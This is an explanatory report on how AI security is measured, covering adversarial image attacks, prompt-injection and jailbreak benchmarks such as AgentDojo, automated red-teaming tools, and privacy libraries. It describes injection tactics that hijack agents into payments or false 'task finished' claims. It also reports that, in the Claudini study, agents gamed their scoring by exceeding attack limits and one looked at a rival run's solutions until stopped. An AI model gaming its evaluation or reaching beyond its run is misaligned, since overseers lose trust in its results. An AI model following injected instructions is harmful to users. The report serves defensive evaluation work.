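Rando and colleagues discuss four objections. One is that the field is finally working on real security, and that the limit on pixel changes in image research was always a simplification. They largely accept this, which is compatible with their view that progress has become harder to measure. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

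Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better than their predecessors, but they see little improvement against the worst attacks. How much this matters depends on the product. A company fighting spam benefits from stopping more of the typical attacks, while a developer worried about catastrophic misuse has to stop every attack.

The remaining objection is that filters and other safeguards around a model may reduce the risk enough, even if the model itself stays vulnerable. This has the most support from deployed systems such as Facebook's, whose layers stop a lot of spam without a robust content classifier. But outsiders can't easily test complicated, secret systems, so companies may feel safer than they are. This is a reasonable argument for giving testers more access, though it doesn't show that the safeguards fail.

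For research that aims at scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend small, well-defined problems like the pixel limit. If researchers can't solve those, they are unlikely to solve vaguer ones.

### Attack papers can mislead too

A flawed test can also make an attack look stronger than it is, as with membership inference on language models. To test such an attack, researchers need some texts that were in the model's training data (members) and some that were not (non-members). Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers guessed. They counted older texts from sources that developers commonly use as members, and texts published after the model's training ended as non-members.

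Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, checked whether members and non-members differed in ways unrelated to the model. They trained a simple classifier on word counts, without access to the language model that the attacks targeted, and compared its AUC with published results. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

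| Test data | Published attack | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia excerpts | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Copyrighted books | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.86 | At least 0.97 |
| Academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On Wikipedia excerpts, the words most useful to the classifier were years such as "2014" and "2023". It had learned to tell the texts apart by date, and the attacks may have been doing the same.

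The Gutenberg books and academic papers came from earlier work by Meeus himself, who had tried to avoid this problem by matching the books' original publication dates. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to the beginning and end of each book. After the researchers removed the first and last tenth of every book, the classifier still scored 0.89, partly because the two groups differed in old-fashioned formatting and offensive vocabulary.

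Meeus and colleagues tested a range of attacks using data that a developer had split at random before training. None did significantly better than chance, including five recent methods that their inventors had presented as improvements. At least ten new methods had relied instead on data sorted by date, and other researchers had used the same data to judge privacy protections and methods for making a model forget.

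The random split is also flawed, because web text repeats itself so much that many "non-members" partly appear in the training data, which makes any attack look worse. Removing the overlapping texts helps, but removing too many leaves an unusual selection that the word-count classifier can again recognise. The poor results do not prove that language models keep their training data private, since a stronger attack might succeed.

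The best remedy is to plan the test before training by setting aside a random part of the data or planting unique random sequences in it. A developer can do this even for a very expensive model, but an outsider studying a finished commercial product can't.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not reproduce some published jailbreak success rates. It attributes this to different definitions of success, newer models, and attacks that transfer poorly from one model to another. By contrast, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) matched published rates when it used settings close to the original ones. These results suggest that the original numbers were often correct for the conditions of the test, but that a company shouldn't assume they apply to its own model.

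### Why there are more attack papers

Researchers also publish more attacks than defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field, known as systematisation papers, and counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security conferences and journals and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues.

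He blames the way researchers earn credit. An attack paper needs to show one new failure, perhaps in one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model less useful. Even if they accept the defence, somebody may break it the following year. Defences can also require new hardware or changes to a production system, which university groups are badly placed to make.

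Citation counts are a crude measure of this because they reflect each review's choice of papers, and they underrepresent recent work because reviews take time to write. A single review can also change the result a lot. One on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on provable robustness cites 19 and 162. Across all 16 reviews, the ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.40, counting duplicates. Leaving out the black-box review lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out the provable-robustness review raises it to 1.92. The provable-robustness review may also explain part of the gap between security and AI venues, if many of its 162 defence papers appeared at AI conferences.

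Carlini and colleagues observe that academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, which is why published re-evaluations break eight or thirteen at a time. Researchers therefore have more incentive to invent new kinds of attack than to develop new defences or routinely check existing ones, so many published defences have probably never been tested by a determined attacker.

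Zhang considers the objection that the field has enough defences and lacks *translation*, the work of making them usable by organisations. Many defences slow a product down, make it less accurate or require new infrastructure, and another paper would not fix that. He accepts that the lack of translation may be the real obstacle in some areas, but argues that defences known only inside companies don't help anyone else learn what works.

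Whether a defence reaches practice depends partly on testing. An engineering team with a limited budget can't try 518 defences, and published results don't reliably show which are worth the effort. Often the team couldn't run the code. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues found 211 papers that proposed distinct image defences and had published their code. They couldn't get most of the code to run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions, and ended up with working defences from 46 papers.

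### Can AI do the testing?

If AI systems could break defences cheaply, designers would have less excuse for weak tests. AutoAdvExBench measures whether language models can break image defences. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to analyse. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

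In the published version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the strongest combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the course exercises but only 37 per cent of the research defences. Differences between models were also smaller on the exercises. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4 broke 79 per cent, but on the research defences the figures were 13 and 30 per cent.

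Much of the difficulty came from untidy code rather than from the defences. In the earlier preprint, the agent that did best on research code couldn't get 20 of the 51 implementations running in the form it needed, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an old version of the TensorFlow library. These attempts cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defence, so a conference could afford to try them on every defence paper it receives. A failed attempt would be weak evidence that a defence works, though, and a successful one would still need checking, because the benchmark may use simplified or badly configured versions of the defences.

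These results come from models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025. *Claudini* (2026) gave newer coding agents the more ambitious task of inventing better attack algorithms. The agents started with more than 30 published methods, a script that scored each attempt and a fixed computing budget. For about 100 rounds, they proposed changes, tested them and built on the results.

Against an openly released OpenAI safety classifier, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80 per cent of harmful requests that the agent had not seen, compared with 48 per cent for the best existing method. Other algorithms, which the agents developed on unrelated models, had a 100 per cent success rate against a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best existing method succeeded 82 per cent of the time, even after automated tuning.

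The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and they did much worse when they started with only one published method. This finding is still useful for testing, because it suggests that designers who run old attacks with default settings are testing against weak versions of them. The researchers argue that every new defence should survive this kind of automated attack before anyone believes the claims made for it.

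However, the method needs full access to the model, so outsiders can't use it on a closed product. It also needs a precise goal, such as making the model produce a chosen phrase, and many of the harms that Rando and colleagues discuss can't be reduced to one. The agents also needed supervision. Late in one run, an agent that could find no more improvements started gaming the test, for instance by exceeding the limit on the attack's length, which raised its training score without improving its results on new cases. Another agent looked at the solutions of a competing run on the same machines and tried to build on them, until the researchers stopped it.

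*AutoDojo* (2026) shows that an automated test can adapt prompt injections to each defence with few queries. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept a static attack's success rate close to its minimum. Adapting the attack raised the success rate against four of them. System-level defences tended to hold up better.

In a later test for *APEX*, AutoDojo with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did little better than the original attacks. The paper leaves this run out of its reported adaptive tests because it put so little pressure on the defence. It also acknowledges that the result applies only to that attack and model, and that a broader test would need stronger attacks.

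## Public benchmarks and what their scores tell a deployer

A benchmark fixes the test cases, the scoring, and often the attacks, so readers can compare results from different teams. A company choosing a model can then look up a score instead of repeating the tests. How well the score applies to the company's own product depends on details that leaderboards rarely make obvious. Two of the best-known security benchmarks are RobustBench, for image classifiers, and AgentDojo, for AI agents.

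### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created *RobustBench* to replace designers' tests of their own defences with a standard one. The main leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker knows everything about the model and may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Earlier researchers had settled on this limit because changes that small should not change the right answer. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the limit is 4 steps.

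The RobustBench team runs the test itself, using a set of attacks called AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it to need no tuning, since badly tuned attacks were a common reason for inflated scores. It has four parts:

1. The first attack follows the gradient of the model's error. Older versions moved the image by a fixed step each time and soon stopped making progress. This one starts with large steps, halves them if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps helped, and then resumes from the best image so far.
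2. The second attack moves in the same way but pursues a different objective, which still works when the model is so confident that the usual gradient rounds to zero.
3. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.
4. The fourth uses no gradients. It sends the model up to 5,000 altered versions of each image and learns from the outputs.

The second attack deals with a surprisingly simple form of gradient masking. If a designer multiplies all of a model's class scores by 1,000, the highest score is still the highest, so the model gives the same answers as before. But its confidence rises to almost 100 per cent, and the first attack may have no gradient left to follow. With $s_k$ for the score of the right class, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, the basic form of the second attack's objective is

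$$-\frac{s_k - \max_{l \neq k} s_l}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}.$$

The factor of 1,000 appears above and below the line and cancels out.

AutoAttack runs its attacks in order, each on the images that survived the ones before. An image counts as correct only if it survives all four. In the notation used earlier for robust accuracy, this gives

$$R \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i] \;\le\; \min_a R_a.$$

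The ensemble's score lies between the true robust accuracy $R$ and the score under the best single attack, so it is at least as close to $R$ as the single-attack score is.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for one defended CIFAR-10 model. Under four separate attacks, the model kept 62.29, 53.92, 51.75 and 51.78 per cent accuracy. Taking the worst result for each image lowered this to 50.38 per cent. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the strongest single attack missed about 137 images that the model misclassified under another attack. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 49.10 per cent, which means another 128 images were misclassified. A designer who had run only the weakest attack would have overstated the model's robustness by at least 13 percentage points.

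Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and did not claim that a model that passed was safe.

### The leaderboard since 2018

The table lists the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench among papers published by each year. Some of the models used extra training images.

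| Papers up to | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 2024 model still ranked first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June. Robust accuracy rose by more than 22 points in the three years to 2021 and by about 7 in the next three, but it has not risen since.

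The entry in second place shows why the leaderboard has a separate column for the best attack anyone has tried. Its designers added a component to the leading model, and the modified model scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. An attack that took the new component into account lowered the score to 73.10 per cent, slightly below that of the leading model alone. Another entry fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent. AutoAttack is a static test, so Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to supplement it with adaptive attacks.

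They also exclude three kinds of model that standard attacks handle badly: those with zero gradients, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every input. Most such defences had relied on gradient masking. The exclusions make the scores more reliable, but a company whose product randomly crops or resizes each photograph won't find a score for anything like it.

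A model shouldn't be expected to score 100 per cent, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the leading model, estimated from a small study with human viewers that this was true of roughly 10 per cent of them. The model still falls well short of human performance. Extrapolating from current methods, the paper estimated that closing the gap would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips.

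### What robustness costs

Robust models make more mistakes than conventional ones when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared models on the leaderboard with conventional models. On CIFAR-10, under the 8-step limit, no robust model matched the accuracy of a conventional model with the same architecture when neither was under attack, and the gaps in direct comparisons were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The best conventional model reached 99.44 per cent.

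A deployer can work out roughly when this is worth paying. The leading robust model gets 6.32 per cent of ordinary images wrong and the best conventional model 0.56 per cent, about one-eleventh as many. Under attack, the robust model gets 26.29 per cent wrong. A conventionally trained model on the leaderboard gets everything wrong, so suppose that the best one would too. If a share $q$ of all inputs are attacks, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when

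$$73.71\,q > 5.76\,(1-q),$$

which means that more than about 7 per cent of inputs have to be attacks. If a mistake on an attacked image costs ten times as much as any other, the threshold falls to about 0.8 per cent. Few companies know either number for their own product, but even a guess at them is more useful for this decision than a place on the leaderboard.

The threshold also assumes that attackers make the kind of change RobustBench allows, but the phishers who blurred and cropped logos had no reason to keep within 8 steps. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argued that changes within that limit would not help attackers much, because even simple detectors spotted nearly all of AutoAttack's altered images. That supports adding a detector, but AutoAttack wasn't designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who knew about the detector would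 try to evade it.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates workplaces in which an AI agent does errands while an attacker tries to hijack it by prompt injection. The four environments are an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has invented data and working tools, such as one that reads a file or sends a payment.

A *user task* is something an honest user might want, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An *injection task* is the attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it and where the agent will come across it during the user task. After the agent has finished calling tools, ordinary code inspects the bank account or inbox to see whether the agent completed each task. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided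 using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The first version combined every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

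The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Some of the additions come from *agentdojo inspect*, a US government version that fixed bugs, dropped poor tasks and added attacks that steal data in bulk. One new injection task in Workspace creates 40 new combinations, so the total can rise quickly without much new variety. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

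AgentDojo reports three scores. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. For the other two, let $u_c$ be 1 if the agent completes the user's task in combination $c$ and 0 otherwise, and let $a_c$ be 1 if the attacker's goal is met. Over $N$ combinations,

$$\text{utility under attack} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c u_c(1-a_c), \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c a_c.$$

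The first formula slightly simplifies the paper's definition, which rules out any harmful side effect. The two scores needn't add up to 100 per cent. In most of the remaining runs, neither the user nor the attacker got what they wanted, often because the agent gave up.

All three scores matter because an agent that does nothing has a perfect attack success rate of zero. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. When not under attack, the 2024 models completed less than 66 per cent of user tasks. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25 per cent of cases, and adding a detector lowered this to 8 per cent.

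The choice of tasks can also make a defence look better than it is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers and found that benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely. A defence can do well on these by making the agent ignore anything that looks like an instruction in a file or web page. But people also ask agents to follow the steps in a setup guide, which requires taking instructions from a file. On tasks of this kind, none of the eight defences Wang and colleagues tested was at once trustworthy, useful and fast.

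Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same weakness from the attacker's side using AutoDojo, an automated test they built. No static attack succeeded against one filter, but adaptive attacks got through it 28 per cent of the time overall, and 64 per cent of the time when the user let attacker-controlled content determine the action. A company whose users mostly make that kind of request should expect a rate closer to 64 per cent.

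### What no successes in 629 tries can show

An agent with a low but nonzero attack success rate could easily resist all 629 attacks. If each attack independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{629}$, which is 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.48 per cent. So even if an agent resists every attack, the test can't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that about one attack in 210 works.

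For a user who meets one attack a year, that would be a small risk. An attacker who could make 1,000 independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.0048)^{1000} \approx 0.99.$$

A tester would need nearly 300,000 independent tests with no failures to show that such an attacker has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting in.

AgentDojo's 629 tests are not independent, because they reuse 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, often with the same wording around the attacker's goal. If an agent resists an injection task during 39 user tasks, it will probably resist it during a fortieth. If the outcome depended only on the injection task, the benchmark would effectively contain 27 independent tests.

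| Independent tests, all passed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of a break-in at that rate, 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 97 | 3.0% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 629 | 0.48% | 38% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% |

An attacker's tries aren't independent either. Sending the same failed message 1,000 times may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the figures in the table. The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test.

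Scores also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Many benchmarks allow one attempt per case, while some adaptive tests allow hundreds and count the case as a success if any attempt works. Results from both kinds of test may be called the "attack success rate". An attack that works 1 per cent of the time scores 1 per cent on the first kind of test and, if its attempts are independent, 92 per cent on the second with 250 attempts.

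Buyers are most likely to see such scores in *system cards*, the reports that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish with new models. To interpret a score, a buyer needs to know how many cases were tested, how many attempts were allowed per case, and whether the attacks were adaptive. It also helps to know who ran the test and whether the product's filters were on, since a company that builds on the bare model may not get those filters. A published score doesn't necessarily come from a release test of the kind described in Bursztein's advice to Google's abuse teams. In a release test, the developer must decide before testing which result would hold the model back.

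### Jailbreak benchmarks and contests

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, test models against jailbreaks. Both combine a fixed list of harmful requests with known attacks and use a language model to judge the tested model's answers. HarmBench compares many automated attacks across many models. JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, and includes a public collection of jailbreak prompts. It also has 100 harmless requests on similar subjects, to catch models that refuse too much.

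The judge is a weak point in both. Besides the problems described earlier, Rando and colleagues note that attackers can manipulate judges, and that people without expertise also struggle to tell whether, say, instructions for a bomb would work. Small errors by the judge matter most when models rarely fail. If a judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, the judge's mistakes make up most of the score for a model that fails 1 per cent of the time, which scores about 6 per cent, and for one that fails 2 per cent of the time, which scores about 7.

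Fixed lists of test cases also become outdated, and public red-teaming contests are one way to replace them. Organisers invite people to attack a model or agent, usually for prizes, and can pass successful attacks to its developer. These attacks can also become test cases for the following year.

Contests are harder to use as measurements. Organisers often report successful attempts as a share of all attempts, so a crowd of beginners makes a model look safer. Contestants also choose targets according to the prizes, and may give up early on a difficult model. Croce and colleagues criticised the image-defence contests of 2017 and 2018 for having a closing date, which meant they captured only the best defences at the time. A contest result is most useful as a list of failures. It is a reasonable way to compare models only if the same people attacked each one with similar effort.

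### When a large collection repeats one attack

Developers also retrain models on successful attacks, and a vendor may advertise how many thousands it used. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this number can be misleading. The study, which Zorz reported on in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (20 November 2026), compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two automated tools that learn to write prompt injections.

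Both tools attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 385 of them and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 187 and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo combinations, using three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two training methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, and fine-tuning, which trains it to copy recorded good behaviour. The table shows how many combinations the most successful of the three attacks worked on.

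| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. In two of those three, the difference is only one or two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from the first row. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 combinations because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. The rates are therefore higher than a random selection would give. The study shows that a bigger collection does not always produce a better defence, but it is too small to show that bigger collections usually produce worse ones.

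He and colleagues think the tools found a few tricks that worked, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, and kept rewording them. To check, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then measured how well the growing collection of strategies accounted for unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith stopped improving early in its run. The researchers' own tool, which earns a reward for each new strategy, reached about 0.60. The comparison favors their tool a little, since its reward uses the same kind of measure.

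Agents retrained with the full PIPETTE method resisted attacks better. Attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 combinations on any of the three models tested this way. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

The study also illustrates why a deployer should ask for all three of AgentDojo's scores. Fine-tuning Llama-8B cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 40 per cent to about 16, and an agent that completes so few tasks gives an attacker less to hijack. A deployer who saw only the attack success rate would miss this and judge fine-tuning the better defence.

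### Saturation and private tests

Ready-made attacks against PIPETTE's agents on Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, according to Zorz. A benchmark is *saturated* when several defences do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them, although adaptive attacks may still do so easily. RobustBench has the opposite problem, because its top score has stayed well below human performance for two years.

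A good score on a public test may also mean that the model was trained on the test. Developers can train on published attacks deliberately, or collect them by accident with other web data. He and colleagues guarded against this by taking their practice tasks from a different benchmark, with no user tasks in common. Even without such training, designers who keep adjusting a defence until its score improves will fit it to the benchmark. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PIArena* that many prompt-injection defences looked effective at first but did much worse on other datasets and attacks.

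One remedy is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a voluntary platform to which organisations contribute unpublished datasets and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests itself, so developers never receive the data, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

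The platform started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, all three tests involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None is described as a test of resistance to attack, so for now the platform shows security buyers how to run a test but gives them no scores they could use. NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data.

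Keeping a security test secret in the same way would stop developers from training on the answers, but outsiders could no longer check the quality of the cases, as the government team did when it found bugs in AgentDojo. The test would also still be static.

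## Public tools for attack testing, privacy and safe model files

A leaderboard covers only the models submitted to it. To test its own product, a company needs software, but research papers rarely come with code that outsiders can use. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *garak* that many published attacks on language models need significant modification before they will run in a general setting. Toolmakers do that work once for everybody, and put many attacks or defences behind a common interface so that a user who has connected a model can try all of them. They also update the code as other software changes, write documentation, and choose default settings for people who wouldn't know what to choose.

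### Testing models against attacks

The best-known early tools were Python libraries for attacking image classifiers: CleverHans (2016), Foolbox (2017) and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART (2018). The user supplies a trained model, some test images with their correct labels, and a limit on how far an attack may change each image. The library runs the chosen attack and returns the altered images. The user then measures the share that the model still classifies correctly, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

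ART is the broadest of the three. In June 2024 it had 60 attacks, compared with 31 in Foolbox and 8 in CleverHans, according to *AdvSecureNet* (2024). It also covers poisoning and model extraction, as *Machine Learning in Python* (2020) noted. But including many attacks doesn't make a test adaptive. In *Ares* (2022), Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues objected that evaluations with these libraries assume the attacker and defender never react to each other. Their simulator, built on ART, lets both sides change strategy.

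Microsoft released Counterfit in 2021 so that security staff could use such attacks. Microsoft's *Counterfit* page describes an automation layer that brings several existing attack libraries under one command-line tool, for models that take text, images or tables. One sample target is a credit-fraud model. ITPro's *Microsoft launches open source tool Counterfeit to prevent AI hacking* reports that Microsoft's red team, the employees who attack the company's own products to find weaknesses, had already used it on Microsoft's models.

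Chatbots needed a different kind of tool because someone has to judge whether their text is harmful, rather than just check a label against the right one, and because the same prompt can get a different answer each time. Microsoft (2024) wrote that Counterfit "did not meet our needs" for generative AI, and released PyRIT, which had begun in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts. The user connects PyRIT to the product and supplies prompts for the kind of harm under test. PyRIT sends the prompts, and a classifier or a second language model scores the answers. In longer conversations, PyRIT uses each score to choose what to send next. It saves every exchange for the user to study.

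In one exercise on a Copilot product, Microsoft's red team used its PyRIT tool to generate several thousand prompts and score the answers in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft says PyRIT helps find areas that deserve a person's attention but does not replace manual testing.

NVIDIA's garak works more like the scanners that security teams run on computer networks. The user names a model or chatbot and chooses *probes*, each of which sends prompts designed to expose one kind of weakness. *Detectors* then mark each answer as a pass or a failure. The user gets a full log of prompts, answers and verdicts, a shorter log of the failures, and a web page that summarises the run with the worst results first. The summary can group results by the OWASP list of risks, which may help security teams that already use that list in their reports.

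Some of garak's detectors only look for key phrases, such as words a model typically outputs when a jailbreak has worked. Derczynski and colleagues warn that such a detector recognises a single known problem and misses new ones. Other detectors are trained classifiers, which also make mistakes. Most of the probes follow a fixed plan, although one module adapts its messages to the model's answers. A clean report therefore mainly means that the model did well on a static test.

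### Lessons from Microsoft's red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Kumar, Zunger and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's red team learned. The second of its eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". The team found that basic techniques, such as prompts written by hand, often worked as well as gradient-based attacks and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks take a lot of computing and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several components of a system.

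This matches what Apruzzese and colleagues had argued from other companies' cases. But it is a judgement from experience, and the team didn't compare the two kinds of attack under equal conditions. Testers who mainly send prompts will also tend to find the weaknesses that prompts can reach. The lesson is also about which attacks work against a product, which is slightly different from which attacks criminals use.

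The paper's evidence is more useful than most academic tests because it covers systems built around a model, which most academic papers leave out. It draws on 80 operations since 2021. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45 per cent of the products were apps and features, 16 per cent plugins and 15 per cent copilots, so about three-quarters were such systems. The other 24 per cent were models.

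### Who uses the testing tools, and which ones last

Vendors, security teams and researchers all use these tools, but the evidence comes from individual cases. Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, and the company added it to its commercial product Azure AI Foundry as a preview feature, according to Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025). Researchers use garak to check other methods. For example, *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) compared its own results with those from 11 of garak's 33 probe categories. We can't tell from these cases how many companies run such a tool before releasing a model, or whether a bad report has ever delayed a release.

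Stars and forks on GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, show public interest but don't measure private use or adoption by industry, as Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) note in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*. Of the 28 robustness-testing tools they studied, only 5 had changes to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Another 22 had none, and the owner of the remaining tool had formally archived it. They estimated that half of such projects become inactive within about 3.4 years and that 30 per cent are still active after five.

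CleverHans is one of the inactive tools, despite having more than 6,400 GitHub stars. Its last code change was in April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Counterfit's last change was in October 2023, according to its Ecosyste.ms record from March 2025.

A project with few recent updates may just be finished, and the mathematics of a gradient attack from 2018 is still valid. But the software that these tools depend on keeps changing, so an old testing library can become as hard to run as the defence code in AutoAdvExBench. A company that builds a release test on one of these tools should plan to maintain the tool or replace it within a few years.

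### Privacy libraries

Differentially private training limits how far any one example can move the model, then adds random noise. The limit was the difficult part to engineer. During training, a *gradient* holds one number for each of the model's parameters and shows how to adjust them to reduce the error. Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients over a batch of examples, which modern chips compute very efficiently without working out each one separately. Private training instead needs

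$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise},$$

where $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$, $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is its length, and $C$ is the greatest length allowed. Any gradient longer than $C$ shrinks to that length, an operation called *clipping*. The sum alone doesn't reveal how long each gradient was, so the software has to find every length before it adds them up.

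There are two obvious ways to do this. Processing examples one at a time leaves most of the chip idle, and processing them all at once takes too much memory. For a model with 100 million parameters at 4 bytes each, one gradient takes 0.4 gigabytes, so a batch of 256 takes about 102 gigabytes. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

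Three libraries deal with this for different programming frameworks. Google's TensorFlow Privacy (2019) wraps the component that updates the model, so that it clips gradients and adds noise. Meta's Opacus (2021), for PyTorch, collects each example's gradient layer by layer during the usual calculation, which avoids the slow loop but can still use a lot of memory. Google's JAX-Privacy lets the user process examples in intermediate-sized groups. It clips the gradients in each group, adds them to a running total and discards them, so with groups of 8, the model in the example needs 3.2 gigabytes for separate gradients at any moment.

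Another method, *ghost clipping*, finds the lengths without building the gradients. In the simplest kind of layer, the gradient for one example is a table of products: each number in the layer's input $a_i$ multiplied by each number in the error signal $b_i$ that comes back from the layers above. The length of such a table is

$$\lVert g_i \rVert = \lVert a_i \rVert \, \lVert b_i \rVert.$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but this formula uses only 2,000 numbers per example. The software combines the lengths from all the layers, multiplies each example's error by its clipping factor, and runs the calculation again to get the clipped sum directly. TensorFlow Privacy and Opacus both offer versions of this for common types of layer. McKenna and colleagues left it out of their library because it requires special code for each type of layer, usually a second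 pass through the model, and an expert to check that it is correct.

They also measured how much slower private training is than ordinary training. The table shows each library's private training speed as a share of ordinary training speed in the same framework, for models with about 10 million parameters.

| Type of model | JAX-Privacy | Opacus |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 48% | 10% |
| State-space sequence model | 100% | 14% |
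| Transformer | 75% | 64% |

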